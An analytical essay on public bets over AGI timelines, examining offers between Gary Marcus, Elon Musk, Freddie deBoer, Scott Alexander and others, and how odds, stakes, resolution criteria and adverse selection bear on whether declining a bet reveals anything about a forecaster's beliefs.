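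The June figures do show why a three-year bet made little sense for him. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He then adds a "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do those jobs and AI that actually does half of them, with a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten. If the two were independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by a gap of under three years would be about 6% (0.25 × 0.25), and even that combination could run well into 2030. Some of deBoer's conditions could break with much less disruption, so 6% is not Alexander's chance of winning, but someone with these views would plainly want a later deadline.

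He also proposed a tight deadline, 2036. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, slightly after that deadline.

Other people had made claims that fitted deBoer's deadline much better. The Substack post that quotes Alexander's reply opens with a prediction from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, dated February 13, 2026. Suleyman expected AI to fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. A bet running to February 2029 would have given him twice his longest estimate, so asking for ten years would have been a retreat from his prediction. Before treating a counter-offer as evasion, a judge should therefore compare the proposed date with the dates the same person had already given. In Alexander's case they match reasonably well.

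A reporter could accurately summarise the exchange as "Alexander declined a bet to 2029 and offered one to 2036." "Alexander accepted" or "Alexander balked" would be shorter but inaccurate.

### Refusals, and the contest between Karpathy and Grok 5

People who refuse a bet often give a reason, which shows what they are refusing. The comments on the Manifold market contain two examples. One commenter had complained that deBoer's conditions were so broad that he could win during an unprecedented boom, and so narrow in one place that he could lose over layoffs in a single occupation. When another user answered, "so bet then", the first replied that betting was pointless because the conditions did not represent "any meaningful outcome". This person objected to the terms and might have accepted better ones. A third commenter, who had looked up the government's employment projections, said they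 don't make long-term bets at all. No change to the terms would have produced a bet, and the refusal is not evidence of what that commenter expected to happen.

The best-known refusal in the AGI dispute concerned a contest, although it is easy to misreport as a refusal to bet. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had also led the AI team at Tesla, said that AGI was about a decade away. Elon Musk challenged him to compete against Grok 5, a forthcoming model from Musk's company xAI. Karpathy replied that he would rather collaborate with it.

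Musk's challenge lacked most parts of a bet. Musk did not put up any money or ask Karpathy to. There were no odds, so there is no break-even probability to compare with anyone's beliefs. Most importantly, the result would not have settled their disagreement. If Grok 5 had easily beaten Karpathy in a programming contest, Karpathy could still have been right about AGI, because a system can beat an expert at one thing and be hopeless at others. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could do nothing except play chess. If Karpathy had won, it would have shown only that one model had lost to one unusually good programmer, and a better model might have followed within months.

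A real bet on the same disagreement would have needed a definition of AGI, a deadline well short of ten years, and a stake from each man. Musk could have offered to pay if no system met the definition by, say, the end of 2027. Karpathy's answer to that offer would have been some evidence about his forecast. Instead, he turned down an invitation to a public match, which people decline for many reasons, including having other priorities.

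The simplest approach is to record the "I'd rather collaborate" exchange as the refusal of a contest and to leave it out of any list of people who wouldn't bet on their predictions. The reply may look like a counter-offer because it proposes something else, but working with Grok 5 would not have tested either man's view of when AGI would arrive.

### Acemoglu's request and Musk's promise

In July 2026 Musk was challenged again, and this time he answered. He had said that money would not matter by 2036, so Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate and economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked him to pledge his fortune to charity by that year. Musk replied that he would do something like that, but gave no details.

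Acemoglu's request is neat because how much Musk would lose depends on whether his own prediction is right. If money has no importance in 2036, he loses nothing that matters by giving it all away. If it still matters, he loses an enormous amount. So the pledge ought to be much easier for someone who is certain of the prediction than for someone who is making it up.

The pledge differs from a bet because Acemoglu risked nothing and Musk had nothing to win. With nothing to win, the break-even probability is 100%, so the pledge makes financial sense only for someone who is certain that money will stop mattering. Even someone who was 95% confident would have a selfish reason to refuse. Someone might also accept for reasons unrelated to AI, since many rich people intend to give their money away anyway.

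Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, promising to give most of his money to charity during his lifetime or in his will. A vague undertaking to do "something like" what Acemoglu asked may therefore add very little to that promise. To add more, he would have to name a larger share of his fortune than the pledge covers, or a date that he can't put off until his death.

This makes the reply a different promise, and an incomplete one. It contains no sum, recipient or binding document, and an outsider could not tell in 2036 whether Musk had kept it. It would be wrong to report that he had accepted Acemoglu's challenge or that he had dodged it, since he did give a sort of yes. Scarborough similarly answered Silver's bet in 2012 by proposing that they both donate to hurricane relief, though his alternative was specific and he could carry it out the same day. In both cases the money would go to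 charity whoever turned out to be right, so neither promise makes being wrong cost more, as a bet does.

The exchange also shows that Musk sometimes responds to public challenges from critics. That makes it a little harder to believe that he never looks at them, but it doesn't establish that he saw Marcus's.

### Offers to nobody in particular

Some challengers address a whole school of thought. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who expected advanced AI later than many of their peers did, published an offer to anyone with short timelines. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes some of the terms. They would bet at even odds that at most one event on a list would happen by January 1, 2026. One event was an AI system scoring above 80% on every task in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. Another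 was a laboratory using more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or hardware worth $1 billion, to train a single model.

Silence in response to an offer like this shows nothing, because the offer wasn't addressed to anyone in particular. Thousands of people held the view in question, most of them presumably never saw the post, and none of them was obliged to reply. A judge can only ask whether anybody accepted, and the place to check is the replies to the original post. The market's wording is not a reliable guide to whether there was an offer or an agreement, since its title refers to "their bet" while its description says that the two men "were offering" one.

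If nobody takes an open offer, that is weak evidence about the group, and its strength depends on how many members saw the offer and how good the terms were. It isn't evidence about any individual member, so a reporter would be inventing a refusal by writing that a particular optimist had "failed to take up" Barnett and Besiroglu's challenge.

Open offers are routine on prediction markets. On the market about deBoer's bet, one trader announced a large order to bet against him at 66%, with "more available if desired." Anyone who thought deBoer's chances were better than 66% could take the other side immediately, without negotiating. The order was for 2,000 units of play money, so no real money was at risk, but it had exact odds, unlike any of Marcus's offers to Musk.

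A public post can also be an offer to just one person. Anyone online could read "A bet for Samo Burja", but its title names the intended recipient, a writer on institutions and technology. Other readers' silence is therefore irrelevant, and the classification depends on whether Burja saw the post and what he said. Marcus's 2022 challenge, by contrast, had several backers and a single target.

### When sceptics are the ones challenged

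Most of the famous challenges were made by doubters to optimists, which can give the impression that only optimists avoid bets. Karpathy's refusal is a partial exception, but he was turning down a contest, and he is a sceptic only compared with Musk, since he expects AGI within a decade. A Twitter thread of October 2022 between the AI researcher Christian Szegedy and Marcus may be another. To call it a refusal by Marcus, a judge would need the tweets showing what Szegedy offered and what Marcus answered, in order, rather than a summary by either man or one of their supporters.

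The deBoer affair is the clearest example of how a counter-offer reverses the roles. Once Alexander wrote that he was game for 2036, he was making the offer and deBoer had to respond. By February 18 deBoer had criticised the new date in public, so he had seen it, but there is no sign that he had accepted the offer, turned it down or proposed different thresholds.

DeBoer had decent grounds for hesitating, because ten years of ordinary growth could breach a limit designed for three. But TBPN reports that he objected to the delay itself, which should not trouble him much. Kling reads deBoer's scepticism as reaching well beyond the three years of his bet, and deBoer told TBPN that AI would not fundamentally remake human life. Someone who believes that should be willing to bet on 2036, with the numbers adjusted. Anyone who counts Alexander's reply as a failure to bet on his beliefs has to count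 deBoer's response the same way.

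## Testing whether the offer could have been accepted

Before holding silence or a counter-offer against someone, readers should check whether a person who sincerely held the stated view could sensibly have accepted the bet. That depends on whether the bet matches the claim, whether the odds fit the confidence the person expressed, whether anyone could tell who had won, and whether there is a judge and a way to collect. Two willing people can usually sort out the judge and the payment in a few messages. A mismatch with the claim is more serious, because the person is being asked to bet on something they never said.

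### Whether the bet matches the claim

In 2022 Musk said he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered a bet based on five tasks, of which AI had to manage three for Musk to win. One was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. A reader commented under Marcus's letter that he had a very good chance of winning even if AGI existed, because AGI might arrive before robots with dexterous enough hands. Another task was to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The reader doubted that any living programmer could do this without testing and fixing the code, so a system far better than any human might fail that task too.

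The reader has a point about both tasks, but the objection matters less because Musk needed only three of the five. A system with no body could fail in the kitchen and still win for him by managing three of the other four. If the coding task really was impossible as written, that system would have to manage the film, the novel and the mathematical proofs. Musk could then lose over a dispute about any one of them, but a system that deserved the name AGI ought to pass all three.

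Another reader asked whether an average person could do three of the five tasks, which is a good test because Marcus had defined AGI by comparison with human intelligence. An average person probably could, but only just. Most adults can follow a film, discuss a novel and cook a decent meal in someone else's kitchen, but very few can do the coding or the proofs. An ordinary person therefore needs the cooking task to reach three, while an AI without a robot needs at least one expert skill instead. This tilts the bet against Musk, but only slightly, since computers were always more likely to master coding than cooking.

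Marcus required breadth because, he wrote, if AI managed only one or two of the tasks, "we can't very well say we have nailed the general part". He was right that a bet on a single task would have been a bet on narrow AI. But any list long enough to test breadth will probably include a task that a real AGI might fail, so it helps to set the pass mark below the full list, as he did.

The mismatch could also have favoured Musk. A program might handle films, novels and proofs and still be useless at most jobs, and Musk would then have won without AGI. Barnett, one of the two researchers behind the open offer to people with short timelines, put the five tasks on the forecasting site Metaculus. Astral Codex Ten (2022) concluded from the forecasts that Musk would probably win, and that anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make money by taking his place. It is therefore hard to argue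 that the terms were designed to make him lose, whatever the reason for his silence that year.

### A claim that one counterexample can refute

The 2024 offer looks much more like a stunt, since a single counterexample would have won it for the challengers. A critic could treat Marcus's remark that he wouldn't take the bet in Musk's place as an admission that it was one.

Marcus's defence is in the same post, where he calls Musk's prediction "a really really strong claim". If Musk meant it as literally as Marcus thought, a single failure would refute it, and Marcus was only pointing this out. Someone who predicts that every train on a line will run on time can't complain if one late train loses them the bet. It is also normal for a challenger to think the other side should decline, since anyone who bets sincerely expects to profit at the other person's expense. The remark therefore shows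 only that Marcus was confident.

But this defence works only if Marcus was right to read the claim so strictly, and not as a claim that AI would be better overall than each person. One reader pointed out that "any" human could mean the least able one, which would set an extremely low bar. On either weaker reading, Marcus added the single-counterexample rule himself, and Musk would have been right to refuse it and suggest another, though he could also have said in one sentence which reading he meant.

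The strict reading is hard to satisfy. Suppose there are 300 kinds of intellectual work worth testing, and AI has a 99% chance of matching the best humans at each. If those chances are independent, its chance of matching them at all 300 is only about 5% (0.99^300). A person could therefore expect AI to be superb at nearly everything and still be right to turn down the 2024 bet, but they couldn't consistently keep making the literal claim.

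Musk's 2026 prediction that AI will be superhuman at anything digital is just as sweeping. The terms of Marcus's offer that year are unknown, so we cannot tell whether he would again have needed only one counterexample to win.

### Whether the odds fit the stated confidence

Musk's "surprised" in 2022 implied a probability well above the 50% that an even-money bet requires, and his "probably" in 2024 implied one at least slightly above it. Even money therefore suited both statements, provided that the bet was on the event Musk had in mind. Someone who is 90% sure of one event can be less sure of a harder one, and needn't bet as if the two were equally likely.

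An argument about this followed the open offer of April 2022. A blog post had given a chance of more than 30% that the world was three to seven years from extremely dangerous AI. In reply, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of them would happen. People could bet against them at even money with a deadline of January 1, 2026, or risk three dollars for every dollar they could win with a deadline of January 1, 2030. Someone who chose the later date and risked $1,500 to win $500, for example, would need to be more than 75% sure of winning.

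Commenters complained that someone who gives AGI a 30% chance has no reason to take a bet that requires 50% confidence, let alone 75%. One of them roughly agreed with the original post but would still have declined the bet. Barnett answered that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give those events a much higher chance.

In principle this is right. If AGI would bring about the events, they must be at least as likely as AGI, and likelier if they could also happen without it. But this doesn't show how much likelier, and going from 30% to 75% is a large assumption to make for someone else. It also isn't clear that AGI would bring about every event. One was a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a commenter said that an AGI might become dictator of every country on earth and still be unable to wash dishes.

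The long odds also made the challengers look more sceptical than they were. At three to one, they needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. After somebody took the 2030 bet, Barnett wrote that he thought he was more likely to lose it than win. The offer was therefore not a firm prediction that AI would miss those milestones.

Two people can both expect to gain from a bet when the odds fall between their honest estimates. The bet on explosive growth between MacAskill's side and Moll's works this way, since one side puts the probability above 20% and the other puts it below. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Tabarrok recalled his quip that a bet is a tax on bullshit, but wrote that he didn't think either side was bullshitting.

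### Seventeen conditions at once

DeBoer's offer to Alexander has the opposite structure to Marcus's 2024 offer, because the sceptic wins only if all 17 of his economic conditions hold in February 2029. Kling noted that this works against deBoer. If the conditions are independent and each is 97% likely to hold, the chance that all 17 hold is 0.97¹⁷, or about 60%.

Economic conditions are not independent, though. A crash bad enough to push unemployment above 18% would probably also hit share prices, wages and profits. When failures come in clusters like this, more of them fall in the same few bad futures, which leaves more futures in which nothing fails at all. The effect can be large, even with every condition kept at 97%:

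| How the failures are related | Chance that all 17 conditions hold |
|---|---|
| No two ever happen together | 49% |
| Independent | 60% |
| A 2% chance of an upheaval that breaks every condition; otherwise each fails independently about 1% of the time | 82% |
| They all happen together or not at all | 97% |

In February 2026, play-money traders on Manifold put the chance that every condition on the list would hold and deBoer would win at 61%. In April, traders in a separate Manifold market, *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, put the chances of the 17 individual conditions at between 71% and 92%. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all 17 holding would be the product of those figures, about 8%. It can't be higher than 71%, the chance of the least likely condition, and the traders' 61% is much closer to that ceiling than to 8%.

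The gap between 8% and 61% probably reflects some bad pricing as well as correlation. The two sets of prices are two months apart, and traders have little reason to tie up play money for three years to push a price from 92% to 99%. One of the conditions priced at 92% is that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, stays below 0.60. The coefficient for American household incomes has been a little under 0.5 for years, so an 8% chance that it reaches 0.60 by 2029 seems far too high.

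If deBoer's chance of winning was about 61%, his offer favoured him, even though he could lose in 17 ways. With $5,000 staked on each side, Alexander could have expected to lose about $1,100. To make the bet fair, deBoer would have had to risk roughly $7,800 against Alexander's $5,000. Kling's estimate of about 60% gives nearly the same result.

### Whether anyone could tell who had won

The condition that traders priced at 71% is that no "occupational category" of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts American jobs, will lose at least half its jobs. The agency sorts workers into 23 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations. A major group could hardly lose half its jobs in three years without a national emergency, but a small occupation could do so without most people noticing.

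One trader on Manifold assumed deBoer meant the major occupational groups, but another answered that the BLS manual uses "category" for the narrow ones. The second trader named interpreters and translators as already very vulnerable. Adding the word "major" would have settled the question. Kling thought deBoer might have been rash to include the condition at all, since he could lose the bet if a tiny sub-category went from 200,000 jobs to 100,000.

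The conditions also don't specify causes, so a pandemic could win the bet for Alexander. In a comment under Kling's article, deBoer wrote that he had found it difficult to set thresholds that a catastrophe unrelated to AI wouldn't break. He could have added "because of AI" to each condition, but then a judge would have had to decide why unemployment rose, and economists can argue about that for decades. He was probably right to stick to the numbers and make them generous.

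Criteria that are easy to apply often match the claim less well. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts about that year, grades a version of Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any single human as "mostly false", and adds that jagged capabilities made it difficult to evaluate. "Jagged" means that AI is very good at some things and poor at others that seem no harder. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to 100k that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The review grades that prediction "false". Taelin's definition was easier to apply, but hardly anyone else defines AGI that way.

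Escape clauses cause trouble too. One person who was willing to take the 2030 bet against Barnett and Besiroglu wanted it cancelled if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. When somebody asked whether the months OpenAI spent evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it counted as a slowdown, the person who had proposed the clause didn't know.

The terms of the growth bet are a good model. They rely on one official series, published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* requires the parties to wait for the bureau's third estimate for that quarter if growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%. Later revisions don't reopen the bet. The parties also agreed to count only human beings if official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

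### Who decides and who pays

Caplan and Karnofsky did almost the reverse. Under the wording Caplan published, Karnofsky wins if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, it is plausible that the world economy was at least four times its 2024 size, or at most half of it. The size is to be judged "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and Caplan himself decides what is plausible. A stranger would be foolish to accept these terms, but Karnofsky risks only $1,000 and evidently trusts Caplan, so vague criteria and an interested judge were good enough. Marcus has accused Musk of misleading the public, so a bet between them would need a neutral judge.

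DeBoer wanted the winner "certified and paid out on February 14th, 2029", according to the passage quoted on Astral Codex Ten, but the conditions don't name anyone to certify the result. Nobody could have known on that day whether all 17 conditions held either, because the Census Bureau normally publishes a year's figures on household income and inequality the following September. The parties to the growth bet avoid this problem by waiting for the BEA's first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, which they expect in early 2034.

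The agreement has no escrow, even though Andrew Ho alone could lose $200,000, and the document calls it an honour commitment backed by reputation. It splits the total into three separate bets between named pairs, so everyone knows who owes what to whom, and adjusts the sums for inflation. Marcus's $500,000 of pledges in 2022 had neither feature. Given Sam Harris's account of trying to collect from Musk, anyone betting against Musk would be wise to have a third party hold the money.

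Still, people who want to bet rarely let the lack of a judge stop them. Nathan Helm-Burger, who took the 2030 bet with Barnett and Besiroglu, seems to have asked for an arbiter in the message accepting it. Moll, MacAskill and the others have put off choosing a judge, and will need one only if there is a dispute. In his 2022 letter, Marcus asked Musk to get in touch about ground rules. Musk could have accepted on condition that they find a judge, so the lack of one is a poor excuse for not accepting.

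### Two offers that found takers

Eight months after his 2024 offer to Musk, Marcus found a taker in Brundage for a bet on AGI that included several of the same tasks. The biggest change was in the pass mark. On Marcus's reading of the 2024 claim, AI was not allowed to fail at anything, whereas in the bet with Brundage it may fail two tasks out of ten. That bet is still demanding, because Marcus and Brundage class four of the tasks as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans, and AI has to manage at least two of those even if it does everything else.

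Brundage can't have accepted because of the odds, since he was the one giving them. The forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance of winning at 17% in January 2025, when he needed about 91% to break even. If they were right, he could expect to lose around $16,000 (leaving aside both men's promise to donate their stakes anyway). Marcus's 2022 offer got no reply, even though forecasts made it look much better for an optimist. The same forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of its five tasks before 2030, but that question, unlike the amended bet, doesn't seem to require a single system.

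Barnett and Besiroglu found two takers. Someone posting as Tomás B. took the 2026 bet at $500 each, and Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 against their $500. The takers needed only two of the seven events to happen, so they could win comfortably on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) even if AI failed the dishwasher task and Tesla's self-driving cars missed the very low error rate set for them. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, long before either deadline.

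Barnett was later surprised that more people hadn't wanted to bet, because he had come to think that almost all of his predictions were poor. He downloaded one of the benchmarks, a set of supposedly competition-level mathematics problems, only after making the offer, and found that many were routine exercises. He had also missed that a coding benchmark could pass incorrect programs. He excused the people who hadn't taken the bet because they would have had to examine the same details to see how good the terms were.

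| | Marcus to Musk, 2022 | Marcus to Musk, 2024 | Marcus and Brundage | Barnett and Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI has to do | 3 of 5 tasks | Everything, on Marcus's reading | 8 of 10 tasks | 2 of 7 events |
| Optimist's break-even probability | 50%, assuming even money | 50%, assuming even money | 91% | 50% for 2026, 75% for 2030 |
| Optimist's stake | $100,000 or more | $1 million or more | $20,000 | $500 or $1,500 |
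| Judge | None | None | A panel | None named in the offer |
| Outcome | No reply | No reply | Accepted | Two takers |

A pass mark that allows some failures plausibly helped get bets accepted, since both accepted bets have one and the 2024 offer didn't. But the 2022 offer also had one and wasn't accepted, so that can't be enough on its own. Small stakes may have mattered more, along with the chance to negotiate. Brundage is named on the terms as a joint author, and he got the robotics tasks removed partly because he had paid less attention to that field.

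Two cases can't prove any of this. They differ from the offers to Musk in the people and the sums as well as the terms, and they stand out only because somebody accepted. Barnett and Besiroglu were addressing a whole forum and needed one willing reader, whereas Marcus needed Musk himself to accept. To find out which term matters, a challenger would have to repeat an offer to the same person with one thing changed. Marcus could come close to such a test by offering Musk the ten Brundage tasks, with the same judges and deadline, for a sum that Musk would hardly notice.

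## Working out what acceptance was worth to the person challenged

Someone can believe a prediction, think the terms of a bet on it are fair, and still be better off declining. The break-even rule covers only the money at stake, which hardly matters to Musk.

### What a million dollars is to Elon Musk

The Bloomberg Billionaires Index put Musk's wealth at $709 billion on July 27, 2026, according to *诺奖得主挑战马斯克* (孙, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A $1 million stake is the same share of his wealth as 14 cents is for someone with $100,000.

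Musk was much poorer when Marcus made the 2024 offer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported that April, from the same index, that he had $185 billion, so the $1 million stake was equivalent to 54 cents for someone with $100,000. Forbes put his fortune at $195 billion, according to The National's *Forbes' list of top 10 billionaires globally in 2024* (2024), which makes the equivalent 51 cents. The $10 million version of the bet would have been equivalent to $5.41, using the $185 billion figure. By December 3, 2026, when NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026) reported that his fortune had passed $900 billion, the equivalent of $1 million had fallen to 11 cents.

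Most of this wealth is in shares, which he couldn't sell all at once. Even if he could get hold of only 1% of the July figure, the stake would be like $14 to the person with $100,000.

The possible gain is just as small. Someone who is 70% sure of winning an even-money bet of $1 million has an expected gain of $400,000, or less than 6 cents on the July scale. According to InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026), Musk's fortune grew by $22 billion in the month to December 1, which works out to about $1 million every two minutes.

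The stake was too small to matter to Musk, so he could not plausibly say that the bet was too big to risk. For the same reason, his critics can't argue that he would have taken the free money if he had believed his own forecast. A bet works as Tabarrok's "tax on bullshit" only if the person making it would notice losing the money.

Two people posting as Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. A commenter there wrote that a bet signals seriousness by its size relative to the bettor's income and resources, so the raw sum makes rich bettors look more serious than they are. Someone with $100,000 who bets $1,000 risks 1% of their wealth. To risk the same share of his July wealth, Musk would have to stake about $7 billion, which hardly any sceptic could match. If Gary Marcus put up $1 million against it, Musk would need to be more than 99.98%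 sure of winning to expect to break even, and nobody should be that sure of a date for AGI. A bet between the two men therefore can't have sensible odds and also be big enough for Musk to care about the money.

Acemoglu avoided this problem by not betting. He wanted Musk to pledge his fortune, which he put at about $1 trillion, and wrote that the pledge would show Musk's belief in AI "with great credibility", as Fortune (2026) reported. The figure was out of date, because Musk's fortune had exceeded $1 trillion only briefly, following SpaceX's stock market listing in June. Even at $709 billion, the pledge would have been 709,000 times Marcus's stake.

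Musk can't have made his Covid bet with Sam Harris for the money. In *Elon Musk bet me $1 million*, Nolan (2025) reports Harris's account of the terms: Musk staked $1 million against a $1,000 bottle of tequila that the United States would not see 35,000 cases. Those odds require 99.9% confidence, for a prize that Musk could easily have bought. Harris is the only source, and Musk's representatives did not immediately respond to Fortune. If the account is right, Musk was happy to make a silly bet with a friend in private. Marcus's offers were different because they came from a critic, were made in public and would have taken some work to settle.

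### Publicity, business and time

Accepting a challenge raises the challenger's standing. If Musk had accepted the 2022 offer, he would have treated Wadhwa and Marcus, who had accused him of misleading the public, as opponents worth answering. Journalists would have had a reason to call them about his AI forecasts until 2029. Musk would also have set a date on which the press would report his error if he turned out to be wrong.

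Missed predictions can make news without a bet, though. In late 2025, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) noted in its headline that he had predicted AGI by 2025 the year before. It cited a May 2024 exchange in which Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product for Google AI Studio, asked Musk how long AGI would take and he answered "Next year." Only the extra damage from losing a bet should count against accepting one. That includes a formal verdict, a winner eager to tell the story, and a payment that reporters can ask about.

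The Harris bet was still news almost five years later, which suggests that the extra damage can last. But much of the story was about a broken friendship and a text that Harris says went unanswered, so a loser who paid promptly would probably get less coverage.

Winning the bet would gain Musk very little. If AGI arrived by the date he predicted, he would get credit for the prediction whether or not he had also won money from a cognitive scientist, and the bet would get little attention compared with AGI itself.

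Accepting a bet might also cost Musk money through his companies' share prices. Marcus argues that Musk has no reason to stop making these predictions as long as they push up his share prices and the media doesn't challenge him. If he's right, a bet would make the predictions more expensive for Musk to make. The loss could be large compared with the stake, because a 0.01% fall in a $709 billion fortune is about $71 million. But investors might admire a chief executive who backs his words with money, and a 0.01% rise would be worth just as much. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

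A payoff table shows how these factors combine. Suppose a forecaster who is 70% sure of AGI by some date is offered an even-money bet of $1 million. The publicity and commercial figures are invented, and they exclude any gain or loss the forecaster would get from being right or wrong without a bet.

| | AGI arrives in time (70%) | AGI doesn't (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | +$1 million | −$1 million | +$0.4 million |
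| Publicity | +$1 million | −$4 million | −$0.5 million |
| Commercial effects | +$2 million | −$10 million | −$1.6 million |
| Total | +$4 million | −$15 million | −$1.7 million |

The forecaster should accept if only the money counts, but should decline once everything is included, even though they sincerely think they would probably win. The break-even rule still works if the stake and the winnings include all the rows. This person then needs to be 15/(15 + 4), or 79%, sure of winning, compared with 50% for the money alone.

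Other figures could easily change the answer. At a belief of 70%, declining is best when the total loss is more than about 2.3 times the total gain (0.7/0.3). At 90% the loss has to be more than nine times the gain, and at 99% more than 99 times, so the excuse gets weaker as the forecaster gets more confident. It works fairly well for Musk's 2024 forecast, which he qualified with "probably". In 2026 he said without a hedge that AI "will" do anything digital at a superhuman level, so the loss would have to be much larger relative to the gain to justify declining a bet on that.

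The table leaves out the time spent on negotiating, which the forecaster loses whoever wins, and the embarrassment of refusing, which counts in favour of accepting. The Next Web asked in a headline why Musk was "too chicken" to bet, though headlines like that don't appear to have harmed him much. If they cost the forecaster in the table $2 million, accepting would be the cheaper choice.

Some people bet as insurance, but a bet on AGI would add to Musk's financial risk, which is another reason for him not to accept. Remmelt staked $5,000 to win $25,000 if the AI market crashed, and called the bet a hedge because in a crash he would want money to fund organising against weakened AI companies. To hedge, Musk would have to bet against his own prediction, since a bet on AGI would pay him when his AI businesses were presumably booming and cost him money when they had disappointed.

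### Why an eager opponent is a warning

A person offered a bet should wonder why the challenger is so keen to make it. The people most eager to make a deal are often those who know something that makes it a bad one for everybody else, a danger economists call adverse selection. The challenger has also picked the claim and usually the test.

*Information, trade and common knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves the extreme version of this worry as a theorem about traders who receive private information. In its example, two people, here called Ann and Bob, consider betting a dollar each on an event. Ann wins if the event happens, and Bob wins if it doesn't. The evidence can take five forms, and Ann and Bob can each only partly tell which form it has taken.

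| Evidence | How likely it is | Ann's chance of winning | What Ann can tell | What Bob can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | It is 5 | It is 4 or 5 |

Suppose the evidence is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she puts her chance of winning at two thirds. Bob knows that it is 2 or 3 and also puts his own chance at two thirds. If they reason no further, they will agree to the bet.

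If they keep thinking, the bet falls apart:

1. Bob would refuse if the evidence were 1, because he would know that Ann had an 80% chance.
2. So if Ann sees "1 or 2" and Bob accepts, it must be 2, and her chance is only 25%. She should refuse whenever she sees "1 or 2". She should also refuse if she sees 5.
3. Bob can reason the same way. If he sees "4 or 5" and Ann accepts, it can't be 5, and at 4 he has only a 25% chance. He should refuse as well.
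4. That leaves Ann accepting only on "3 or 4" and Bob only on "2 or 3". Both accept only if the evidence is 3, where the bet is a coin toss.

Neither of them can expect to gain from a coin toss, so if they dislike risk even slightly, they won't bet. Each has learned from the other's willingness to bet that the bet isn't as good as it looked. The economist Milton Harris named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

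Public disputes about AGI don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. If they did, accepting a bet would always be a mistake. One assumption is that people agree on how to interpret the evidence, even if they have seen different parts of it. Musk and Marcus have watched many of the same systems improve and disagree about what the improvement means. Remmelt and the other Marcus published their probabilities of a crash, about 25% and 4%, and still bet, each knowing the other's view. By their own estimates, they could expect to gain $2,500 and $3,800 respectively.

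The theorem also assumes that people have already made every trade they wanted before the new information arrives. Musk and his critics had no such earlier round of betting. The parties must also be rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know it, and so on without end. In the example, Ann and Bob still bet if each checks only that the other's naive reasoning would lead to a yes. Finally, the theorem assumes that nobody bets for attention or to contribute to public debate, which was the stated aim of Marcus and Brundage.

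A milder warning remains, and its strength depends on who knows more. Musk probably knows more about the date of AGI, because he runs a company that builds AI and sees models before the public does, so adverse selection on that point should have worried Marcus. But Marcus knew more about the five tasks of 2022 because he helped write them, and Musk might reasonably have suspected a catch.

The suspicion has to be strong to justify declining at even money. Suppose Musk was 70% sure of winning on fair terms, and thought a hidden catch would cut his chance to 30%. He should still have accepted unless he thought a catch was more likely than not. He could have had somebody check the terms, or proposed his own. Suspicion would have been wrong with Barnett and Besiroglu, whose terms turned out to be better for the takers than Barnett had realised.

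### Whether experts avoid vague bets

Nobody can calculate the probability of AGI by 2029 the way they can calculate the odds on a roulette wheel, and many people dislike betting when they can't know the odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two boxes of balls. One holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and the other holds 100 red and green balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on a draw from the first box, whichever colour wins. Psychologists call this ambiguity aversion, and it might seem to excuse a forecaster who won't bet on AGI.

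In *Preference and Belief* (1991), the psychologists Heath and Tversky tested whether the dislike extends to people's own judgements. They asked 55 students 30 multiple-choice questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer. The students then chose between betting on their answer and betting on a lottery with a chance of winning equal to their stated confidence. A student who was 75% sure, for instance, could bet on being right or on drawing a chip numbered 1 to 75 from a bag of 100.

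The students' choices depended on how much they thought they knew. If they had disliked vagueness in general, they would have favoured the lottery throughout. The 26 who played for money chose their own answer 29% of the time when their confidence was 50% or less, and 55% of the time when it was 75% or more. Among those who played for course credit, the shares were 22% and 69%.

Confidence and knowledge tend to go together, so Heath and Tversky ran another experiment to separate them. They asked 108 students to predict events such as the next Oscar for best picture. When students thought their guess was more likely wrong than right, they still chose to bet on it rather than on the matching lottery 61% of the time if they knew the subject well, compared with 36% if they didn't.

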